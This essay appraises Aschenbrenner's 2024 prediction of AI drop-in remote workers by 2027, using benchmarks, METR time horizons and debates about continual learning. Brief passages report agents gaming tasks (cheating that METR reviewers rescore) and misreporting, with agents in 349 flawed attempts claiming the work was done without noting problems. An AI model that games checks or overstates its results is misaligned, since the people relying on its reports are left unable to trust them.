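# The prediction that AI agents will work as drop-in remote workers by 2027

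## What was predicted, and what would count as its coming true

A drop-in remote worker is an AI agent that can take a computer-based job as a new hire would, without the employer rebuilding its processes around it. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that something close to this would exist by about 2027. The prediction is a small part of the series, which runs to about 165 pages, but it is one of the easier parts to check because it describes what such a system would do in an ordinary office.

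Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at 15, graduated first in his class at 19 and later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI much more capable than its makers. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports his explanation that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company saw as a leak. He released the essays on 4 June 2024 and launched an investment fund based on the same thesis, so he has had a financial stake in a fast timetable from the start. The fund's record is poor evidence for or against that thesis. *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026) reports that bets on AI infrastructure helped the fund grow more than tenfold between late 2024 and mid-2026, and that it then lost an estimated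 $30 billion in July 2026 on positions taken with borrowed money.

### The wording

The chatbots of 2024 answered questions in short exchanges. Aschenbrenner wrote that they were held back partly by a lack of long-term memory, very limited use of a computer, and a lack of knowledge about the user's company. He compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to a smart new hire who arrived five minutes ago and has not yet read the documents or talked to the team. He expected growth in computing power and "unhobbling" (changes that let a model use abilities it already has) to turn the chatbot into a coworker.

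The central passage describes an agent that "joins your company, is onboarded like a new human hire", messages people on Slack, uses the company's software and makes pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). On a big project it can do "the model-equivalent of a human going away for weeks" and finish the work independently. Aschenbrenner expected "something that looks a lot like" a drop-in remote worker, which leaves some room for interpretation.

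Aschenbrenner is less clear about how many jobs this worker should be able to do. The details he gives, especially pull requests, suggest a software engineer. But he also wrote that employers could drop the agents in "to automate all the jobs that could be done remotely". And he tied them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) describes as AI that can carry out complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Aschenbrenner's own bar for AGI was a system that could fully do his job or his friends' jobs, including the work of an AI researcher or engineer. An agent that could replace only programmers would therefore fulfill much, but not all, of the prediction, because accountants, recruiters and paralegals can work remotely too.

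### The date and the hedges

"By 2027" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. On 5 December 2026 the first reading leaves less than four weeks and the second almost thirteen months. Aschenbrenner's headline claim, that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", does not settle the matter, but his calculation nearly does. He compared progress in the four years before GPT-4 with the progress he expected in the four years after it, "through the end of 2027". (GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so four years to the month would end in March 2027. He rounded up.)

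On the day the essay came out, he gave a slightly later range in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, saying that models would match the smartest experts by "2027-2028" and would by then be almost like a drop-in remote worker. A few minutes later he spoke of "the 2027 model", with which a company would no longer need the software engineer. The end of 2027 seems the fairest deadline, though a worker that arrived in mid-2028 would still fit the range he gave in the interview.

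Patel also pressed Aschenbrenner on the step he considered missing, which was getting a model to plan and correct its own errors over long stretches of work. Aschenbrenner guessed that this would take six months to three years, or until sometime between December 2024 and June 2027.

His confidence varied. He gave no probability for "strikingly plausible", and "We are on course for AGI by 2027" sounds firmer. Soon after, he wrote that "the error bars are large" and that progress might stall if developers ran out of training data, the long trends broke, or unhobbling fell short and left the world with "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". He also thought a breakthrough could bring AGI sooner. In an addendum, he accepted that reasonable people could disagree about the median date, but he thought the single most likely year was later in the decade. If the rapid growth in computing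 did not produce AGI within five to ten years, he wrote, it might be a long way out.

These hedges are a better defense of his general outlook than of his prediction of drop-in remote workers. If 2027 ends with excellent chatbots but no AI coworkers, that prediction will have failed, even though he named the outcome in advance.

He has not moved the date back since. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told investors in a letter of 24 November 2026 to expect AI far beyond human ability in 2028. That fits the original timetable, which put AGI in 2027 and superintelligence perhaps a year later.

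### Similar promises from company leaders

Heads of AI companies made related forecasts over the following year. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He meant a system that accepts tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and works through them as a smart employee would. This is very close to what Aschenbrenner described, but Amodei's earliest date is a year sooner. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his blog post "Reflections" that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and change what companies produce. This is a much weaker claim, since almost any agent in commercial use could count as having joined the workforce.

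By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as the scenario *AI 2027* notes (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* treats 2027 as the most likely single year, though its median estimates are somewhat later. The executives' agreement lends little support to 2027 in particular, because "within five years" reaches to 2030 and all three were selling the technology they were forecasting.

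### How an agent works, and how to measure its working time

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a chat channel. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it the goal and a description of the available tools. The model writes an action, such as a command to open a file. The scaffold carries out the command and returns the result as new text, and the model writes its next action. This loop continues until the work is finished or the scaffold stops it.

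A better scaffold can make the same model much more useful. Aschenbrenner cited SWE-bench, a test built from real software engineering tasks. GPT-4 solved about 2% of them alone, and between 14% and 23% inside the scaffold of Devin, an early coding agent. He offered Devin as a first glimpse of the remote worker but admitted that he did not know how well it worked in practice.

The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. It is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 had a window of about 2,000 tokens, GPT-4 reached 32,000 at its release, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro passed a million in 2024. The window matters for office work because a model ordinarily carries nothing over from one session to the next. Whatever an employee would remember from a month of meetings has to be in the window, or in notes that the scaffold stores and retrieves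 as needed. Aschenbrenner thought a very long window might be enough to onboard a model much as a company onboards a person.

The "weeks" in the prediction are weeks of human working time. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at roughly 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week. A work week is then 100 × 60 × 40 = 240,000 tokens, and a month is about a million. GPT-4 could sustain a useful chain of reasoning for only hundreds of tokens, or a few minutes of human thinking at that rate.

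The length of a task is better measured by how long a human expert would need to deliver the same finished work than by how long the agent runs. Aschenbrenner supposed that models might start out at about five times human speed, which would fit a 40-hour week of thinking into eight hours, and he expected that researchers could later raise this to a hundred times, which would cut it to 24 minutes. An agent that finishes three weeks of human work in an afternoon therefore does what he predicted, while one that needs three weeks for an afternoon's work does not. Token counts are also a rough guide, because an agent can produce a million tokens without making progress.

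### Four tests

Aschenbrenner named three ingredients that would turn a chatbot into a coworker: onboarding, the ability to work on long problems, and the use of a computer. Each provides a test, and a fourth comes from his argument that employers would find the remote worker far easier to adopt than earlier AI. He didn't specify a success rate or a number of hours, so the thresholds below are based on what an employer would reasonably ask of a person. For the prediction to come true, the same agent has to pass all four tests across a normal range of computer-based jobs.

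| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Onboarding | With the accounts, documents and introductions that a new hire gets, the agent is useful within about a month and retains what it has learned | Someone has to supply the background again for every task, or colleagues keep correcting the same mistake |
| Tools and colleagues | The agent works in the software that staff already use, and exchanges messages, questions and drafts with them | The agent works only in its own window, on material that people paste in |
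| Weeks of work alone | The agent completes projects that take a human expert at least 80 hours, about as dependably as a competent employee | The agent manages only hours or days of work, or people have to step in to keep the project on course |
| Little integration | The employer prepares for the agent about as much as for a new hire | The agent pays off only after the employer has redesigned its workflows, data or software |

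The month allowed for onboarding comes from Aschenbrenner's comparison with a smart new hire, who is not much use after five minutes but quite useful after a month. Providing access and documents is easy, but new employees also learn things that nobody has written down, such as which client dislikes phone calls or whose approval really counts. An agent that performs well only after an engineer has spent weeks writing its instructions is not much like a new hire. There is an argument for allowing more time, though. Aschenbrenner pointed out that a company could train one automated researcher and then copy it, and an employer might gladly spend several months training a worker it can duplicate.

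His list for tools and colleagues included Zoom calls, email, shared documents and the company's apps. A ready-made connection to the company's email should count, even if the agent never moves a mouse pointer, provided that an ordinary administrator can switch it on. The social half of the test is harder to satisfy, because a coworker notices when a request is ambiguous and asks the right person before spending a week on the wrong thing.

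The figure of 80 hours is the smallest reading of "weeks", two work weeks of 40 hours. An agent working alone can still have some contact with people. In the interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner described agents that go off, write a first draft, get feedback and come back for more instructions, as employees do. But an intervention counts against the agent. An intervention is any point during the task when a person corrects or redirects the agent because it has gone astray. Cheating also counts against it. An agent that gets a project marked as done in a way the setter did not intend has not completed the project.

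A drop-in worker differs from a very good tool in how little work a business must do to integrate it. Aschenbrenner thought that intermediate models would take "tons of schlep", meaning tedious effort, to fit into a business, and that many companies would still be doing this work when the remote worker arrived and made it unnecessary. Economic gains might then come in a sudden jump, which he called a "sonic boom". In the web version of *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects this effect, but in the PDF he writes only that it might happen. He told Patel more bluntly that he was "so bearish" on start-ups that build products around existing models, because they were betting on stagnation.

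His more recent remarks fit this test less well. Lutz reports that he now talks of "agent swarms", hundreds of agents working in tandem under a few people, and that two employees at his own firm do the work of about 60 software engineers. That would be a great deal of automation, but a young investment firm can organise its engineering around agents from the start. Its experience is weak evidence about an insurer with thirty years of procedures and software that staff are reluctant to change.

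Slow adoption alone would not show that agents had failed to integrate as predicted. Aschenbrenner allowed that regulation or society's choices could hold AI back in medicine and law. A hospital being forbidden to use an agent that could do the work would not count against the prediction. It would count against the prediction if the hospital were allowed to use the agent but gave up after a year of trying to connect it to the patient records.

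## Why chatbots were expected to become workers

Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power behind leading models and the efficiency of their algorithms were each growing by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. Together, those rates would multiply effective computing power 10,000 times in four years, though his best guess was 100,000 times. He expected another leap as large as the one from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-schooler.

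A leap like that would produce a much cleverer chatbot, but an employer would have limited use for one that forgets each conversation and can't open a spreadsheet. The rest of the argument therefore depends on unhobbling, or removing such limits. Aschenbrenner thought models had far more ability than they could use. His simplest example was mathematics. A person who had to answer a hard problem with the first thing that came to mind would usually fail, and until about 2022 most people asked language models to answer this way. Prompting a model to write out its steps, a technique called chain of thought, helped as much on such problems as a tenfold increase in computing power.

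Aschenbrenner's best evidence came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which tested versions of GPT-4 on a set of tasks for agents. All the versions used the same underlying model. According to *Situational Awareness*, the raw model completed 5% of the tasks, the version OpenAI released completed 20%, and a version with further training, better tools and a better scaffold completed nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner called such improvements "unhobbling". Earlier unhobbling had turned a text predictor into a chatbot, and he inferred that the next round would turn the chatbot into a coworker.

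The METR figures show that unhobbling can bring large gains, but not how much more of it a chatbot would need to become a dependable worker. Aschenbrenner conceded that this part of his forecast was the hardest to quantify. He said chatbots lacked background knowledge of the job, the ability to think for longer, and the use of a computer.

### Onboarding through a longer memory

Aschenbrenner thought that GPT-4 was already smart enough to do a decent part of many people's jobs, and that a long context window could supply the background it lacked. Gemini 1.5 Pro had already provided some support for this idea by using a dictionary and a grammar in its context window to learn a language with almost no presence on the internet.

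Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, but reading doesn't, so the model loses what it learned from a text once that text leaves the context window. In 2024, long windows also worked much better for taking in text than for producing it. Aschenbrenner admitted that a model writing at length would eventually get stuck or go wrong.

Recall has improved a great deal since then. One standard test requires a model to find the right one of eight similar passages in a very long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that Astra scored 96.3% on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8%.

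Even a million tokens will not hold everything that happens in a job over several years. When the context window fills up, the model usually writes a summary of the work so far and continues from that, a process called compaction. Each round can lose something important, such as why an earlier fix failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can instead keep notes that carry over from one window to the next, and it can search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature that would become the default within weeks.

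An agent can cope by using notes, much as a forgetful but well-organized employee might. Notes work for facts that somebody wrote down or that came up during the work, as long as the agent realizes it should look for them. It is less clear that notes can hold a skill.

### Thinking for weeks instead of minutes

Aschenbrenner equated 100 tokens with a minute of human work, treating each token as a word of a person's internal monologue. He used this rate to estimate how much longer a model would have to think. The first two columns below come from *Situational Awareness*, and the third applies his rate to the lowest number in each row.

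| Tokens | Aschenbrenner's equivalent in human work | Lowest number in the row, at 100 tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | 1 minute |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 10 minutes |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Hundreds of thousands | A work week | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Millions | Multiple months | About 167 hours, or just over four work weeks |

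At this rate, a work week comes to 240,000 tokens and two weeks to 480,000, about a thousand times the few hundred that GPT-4 could use well.

Aschenbrenner called this gap an overhang because he believed the models were nearly able to use the extra thinking time. He estimated its value from Jones's 2021 experiments with the board game Hex, in which about 1.2 orders of magnitude more computing power during play could make up for one order of magnitude less in training. If language models followed the same rule, four more orders of magnitude of thinking would be worth 4 ÷ 1.2, or about 3.3, orders of magnitude of training. Aschenbrenner rounded this to three and compared it to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. However, most office projects lack the fixed rules and clear winner that Hex has.

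He was right about the method, reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever worked. He guessed that a small amount of it might teach a model to plan and to catch its own errors. Later in 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning on math and coding problems with checkable answers. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel, though skeptical about much else, was impressed by how the models broke a problem down and changed course when a line of thought wasn't working.

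The exchange rate between tokens and human thinking has held up less well. Critics considered it arbitrary. People don't think at a steady 100 words a minute, much of their thinking isn't in words, and a model's token doesn't necessarily represent as much thinking as a person's word.

Token counts from real tests now allow a rough check. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long computer tasks from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has a median task that takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. That is 96 minutes, or 9,600 tokens at Aschenbrenner's rate. GPT-5.5 wrote 37,100 tokens per task on average. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 224,000, almost a full work week by the same rate, and still completed only about a fifth of the tasks. (The token counts are averages, the human time is a median, and the tokens include commands as well as reasoning, so the ratios are only approximate.)

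Aschenbrenner could reply that he only needed the right order of magnitude. If a model needed 20 times as many tokens as he assumed, two weeks of work would take nearly ten million tokens. That would cost about $3,100 at the same cost per token as Opus 4.8's runs, and many employers would pay that for two weeks of skilled work.

The bigger problem is that extra tokens can bring little progress. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks whether its limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.8 used six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and scored about five points higher on partial credit and less than eight points higher on completed tasks. An agent that has misunderstood a task gains little from thinking about it for longer. METR's best-known measurements are based instead on the length of the tasks that agents can finish.

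### Using a computer

Aschenbrenner considered computer use the most straightforward of the three. He expected models that could interpret images to soon operate a computer as people do, without a special tool for each program. In the method developers adopted, the scaffold sends the model a screenshot after each action, and the model replies with a place to click or keys to press. Anthropic was the first to release this capability, as a beta in 2024, according to Fortune (2026), and its competitors followed.

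The best-known test is OSWorld, which gives agents short jobs on a real desktop, with a typical one taking a person about two minutes. When researchers introduced the test in 2024, people could do about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%, according to the original abstract, which LLM Stats reproduces. By August 2026 the leading agent had reached 90.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test. Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% working only through the screen, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The human figure comes from the older version, so it isn't exactly comparable with these scores.

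The best models now have little trouble with ordinary office software, too. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, had agents edit files in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint for *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026). The agents saw only screenshots, and a program checked the saved files item by item. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% on 52 tasks, and most of their lost points came from two tasks that involved following a drawn line. The firm tried to make the tasks harder but found no fair way to separate the top models.

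The agents were worse at noticing their own mistakes. Across all the models, 400 finished attempts lost points, often because the agent had misread a value on the screen. In 349 of them, the agent reported the work as done and mentioned no limitation.

Editing one file is a small part of most jobs, and XLANG Lab designed *OSWorld 2.0* to be closer to a real working day. In one of its 108 tasks, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the company's guidelines, match receipts in an email account against bank charges, find the employee's details in an earlier report, and fill in an old-fashioned web form. A new email may arrive partway through and change the claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent is supposed to ask the user, played by another model.

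In June 2026 the best agent on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the available credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks in full. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents forgot instructions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their results. They rarely had trouble clicking in the right place. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

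Reported scores have since risen, but they can't be compared with the 20.6% because they give partial credit and cover only a subset of tasks that can run offline. In September OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. In its simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, less than half the time a person needs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such tests, charts the stricter measure, which counts a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent that passes all but one on an expense claim gets a high partial score even if it sends the money to the wrong account.

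### How wide the gap was

Some early readers of the essay accepted that models would get smarter but thought the gap between a chatbot and an agent was much wider than Aschenbrenner supposed. For instance, long context windows already existed and had helped less than one might have expected.

These readers were partly right. In a little over two years, agents went from completing one in eight short computer tasks to completing about nine in ten, so the gap was easier to close than it looked. But Aschenbrenner's list only partly covers the weaknesses that remained in *OSWorld 2.0*. An agent can have every document, millions of tokens and perfect control of the mouse, and still fail to notice that an email has changed the job. He did count planning and error correction as part of longer reasoning, but he thought they might take only "relatively small" algorithmic improvements, which now looks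 too optimistic.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tests more directly whether the gap has closed. She tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, though two top its index of AI capabilities.

Patel had proposed a different test in 2025. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers, had told him to expect agents to use computers reliably by the end of 2026. A person could tell an agent to do their taxes, and it would collect the receipts, email people for missing invoices and submit the form. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an agent could do this for his small business as well as a competent manager could in a week. He had two main reasons for doubt. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, which makes training slow, and there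 is no vast archive of recorded computer use to learn from, as there was for text. The results on short tasks suggest that the lack of data was less of an obstacle than he feared, but they don't settle his bet, which was about a week of work.

### Learning on the job

Patel's more important objection was that language models don't learn on the job. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, and they stayed at five. His human editors had also started out with a lot to learn, but they noticed small things and got better. He argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and that an AI without this ability, which researchers call continual learning, can't hold a job.

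Patel compared repeatedly revising a model's instructions to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student plays once, makes a mistake and is sent home. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play after reading the notes. Better notes would not make this method work, because learning an instrument takes practice.

He acknowledged that models learn within a session. If he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed it to the model, its next suggestion was often good, but the model lost the lesson by the end of the session. Compaction, which replaces a long session with a summary, didn't solve the problem even in programming, where most of what matters is already in text. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would sometimes undo an improvement he and the model had worked hard on because the summary had left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032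 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He thought that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

Two replies to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay dispute how fundamental the problem is. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is not so different from reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, he wrote, but they are improving at both. He added that some training on Patel's own examples would probably fix the transcripts, and that software engineering agents usually failed for other reasons, such as confusion. An author of *AI 2027* put even odds on continual learning by the end of 2028, arguing that AI systems able to outdo human programmers would speed up the research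 needed to solve it.

Greenblatt's first point is persuasive but limited, because a difference in degree can be large enough to get a worker fired. For example, an employer would not keep a new hire who needed a thousand examples to learn how a client likes to be addressed.

In December 2025, Dwarkesh (2025) made a further argument based on what AI companies were doing. They were paying suppliers to build practice environments where models learned specific skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that there would be little point in teaching models these skills in advance if they would soon be able to learn on the job. This is suggestive but not decisive, because a company might train its agents in Excel anyway, just as an employer prefers to hire people who already know it, and every copy of an agent would benefit from the training.

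Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel about the problem, but people at Anthropic were more hopeful. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei as saying there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

An AI agent could learn on the job in broadly two ways. The first is to update the model's weights as it works. This runs into catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the model already knew, and a day's work usually provides too little data to teach it much. *Prosaic Continual Learning* outlines the second, which leaves the weights unchanged and relies on long context, good summaries and detailed documentation. An agent that wrote and read its own notes well enough might behave as if it were learning.

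The clearest practical progress of 2026 has been of the second kind. Codex's searchable history addresses Patel's complaint about compaction, because the reason for an old decision remains available even if the notes omit it. It doesn't solve the saxophone problem, since having a complete record of every lesson doesn't make someone able to play. By August, Patel was writing about the consequences of models that learn after release. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he expects them to disrupt safety rules written for fixed models, but he still describes them as a future development.

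Office tests from Artificial Analysis show why continual learning matters even for very capable models. For four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the lost points came from items that the model got wrong on every attempt. This shows that the agents repeated many of their mistakes consistently. It doesn't show that they were unable to learn, because nobody corrected them between attempts. A person will often stop making a mistake after being corrected once, while an agent needs a note of the correction and has to consult it. A good test of continual learning would be to leave an agent in one job for six months and compare how often colleagues had to correct it in the first week and in the last.

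### Why the gains might come all at once

Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom", a sudden jump in economic gains, depends on AI improving faster than companies can reorganize around earlier, weaker models. If it does, managers have a reason to wait. Suppose an insurer needs two years to rebuild its claims department around today's agent, but an agent released next year will be able to handle claims without any reorganization. The insurer would do better to wait a year. If many companies wait, AI will contribute less to the economy before the drop-in worker arrives, and the jump will be larger when it does.

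Computer use supports part of this argument, because an agent that can work from the screen needs no special connection to old software. But it costs more than using code tools. When Artificial Analysis gave agents code tools in place of the browser, the cost of an attempt with Opus 5.5 fell from $2.90 to $0.94, and the score improved slightly. On longer banking tasks, code tools cut the cost by about 80% for one model and 90% for another. A company can therefore put an agent to work without much preparation, then build direct connections for the jobs frequent enough to justify them. This makes adoption easier, as Aschenbrenner expected, but it also suggests that value will rise steadily rather than in a sudden jump.

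The jump also depends on agents becoming good enough at many jobs at about the same time. If they can handle invoices one year and contracts two years later, the gains will come in smaller steps. Some of a company's preparation for weaker agents, such as writing down its procedures and sorting out who may see which files, will also be useful for stronger ones.

Patel accepts that a true drop-in worker would spread quickly, so he treats slow adoption as evidence that it doesn't exist yet, at least where no law or policy stands in the way. A section of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) is titled "Economic diffusion lag is cope", where "cope" is slang for a comforting excuse. He had already written in June that large companies were holding back because it was hard to get humanlike work out of the models, not because their managers were stodgy.

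He too expects a jump in value eventually, once models can learn on the job. Copies of one model could work in thousands of different jobs and pool what they learned, which no human workforce can do. But he expects some warning first, because competition pushes AI companies to release new abilities early, and the first version of continual learning will probably work badly.

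## Tests on tasks timed against human experts

Tests of computer use show whether an agent can handle office software, but few of their tasks take a person more than a few hours. METR, whose GPT-4 results Aschenbrenner cited, keeps the best-known record of how long a task agents can complete. It estimates a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

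By November 2026 the best 50% horizon was about one work week and doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it would pass three work weeks in May 2027, well before the deadline. Employers would care more about the 80% horizon, which is shorter and would probably reach three work weeks in early 2028.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a clear criterion for success, so a program can score the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical examples.

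METR first pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals average about five years of relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people attempt a typical task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For example, times of two, four and eight hours have a geometric mean of four hours and an ordinary average of four hours 40 minutes. If too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

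METR then puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in a separate test set. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR rescores them where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results for each model. If p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time for the task, the curve has this form:

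log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The number α reflects the agent's overall ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At 50% success the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. At 80% success the odds are 4 and their logarithm is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2 to the power (α − 1.39)/β.

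For example, if α = 3.19 and β = 0.6, with t in hours, the 50% horizon is about 40 hours and the 80% horizon is about eight hours. On the same curve, the agent has a 35% chance of completing an 80-hour task and a 28% chance of completing a 120-hour task. An agent with a 50% horizon of one work week would therefore complete some three-week tasks, though an employer could not rely on it to do so.

When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than the people METR timed. METR does not count many small jobs as one long task. It would treat a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. For long tasks, it wants work like debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

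A 50% success rate often reflects consistent success on some tasks and consistent failure on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found more generally that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. An employer may therefore be able to learn which jobs to give the agent, but retrying a failed job will often not help.

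### From seconds to a work week

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of a few seconds at most. From then until March 2025, when METR published the method, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR nevertheless judged in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the models available then could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance.

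In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 tasks. The table gives 50% horizons on the enlarged suite. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
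| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

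Changing the tasks also changed the trend. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 days on the new one, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which steepened the trend between them. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty but considered the new suite better overall.

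The two suites also provide less independent confirmation of the trend than they might seem to. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, points out that they share 155 tasks and 1,707 individual runs.

On 20 November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

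The earlier figures fit this rate reasonably well. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of a little over five hours in November 2025, and Astra had one of about 40 hours when OpenAI released it ten months later. That is a 7.5-fold increase, or 2.9 doublings at about 3.4 months each. The comparison is rough because METR used different tasks for the two models.

In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. The result is close to the higher figure. By March, after seeing Opus 4.6's score, she had decided that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. So far that looks too high, although an agent could still be better at the kind of software tasks she had in mind than at METR's newer, more open-ended ones.

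### From one work week to three

Tripling the 50% horizon from 40 hours to 120 takes about 1.58 doublings (log₂ 3), or 5.7 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Counting from the November update, the horizon would reach the 80-hour threshold in March 2027 and 120 hours, or three work weeks, in the middle of May.

The same calculation for the 80% horizon can start from about eight hours, which the slope of 0.6 used above gives for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons projected from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI measured on its employees' real work and 41 times as long as Google did. These ratios imply a similar estimate, with projected horizons of roughly six to nine hours.

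The 80% horizon has to grow tenfold from eight hours to reach two work weeks, and fifteenfold to reach three. The table shows when it would reach each length at the recent rate and at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days.

| Horizon | Target | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 196 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, from 40 hours | 80 hours | 1.00 | March 2027 | June 2027 |
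| 50%, from 40 hours | 120 hours | 1.58 | May 2027 | September 2027 |
| 80%, from 8 hours | 80 hours | 3.32 | November 2027 | September 2028 |
| 80%, from 8 hours | 120 hours | 3.91 | January 2028 | December 2028 |

Even if progress slows to the long-run rate, the 50% horizon therefore reaches three weeks by the end of 2027. The 80% horizon reaches two weeks by then only if the recent pace continues for another year. METR plots models by release date, and Astra came out in September, so one could move every date about two months earlier. An 80% horizon of three weeks would then arrive in November 2027 at the recent pace.

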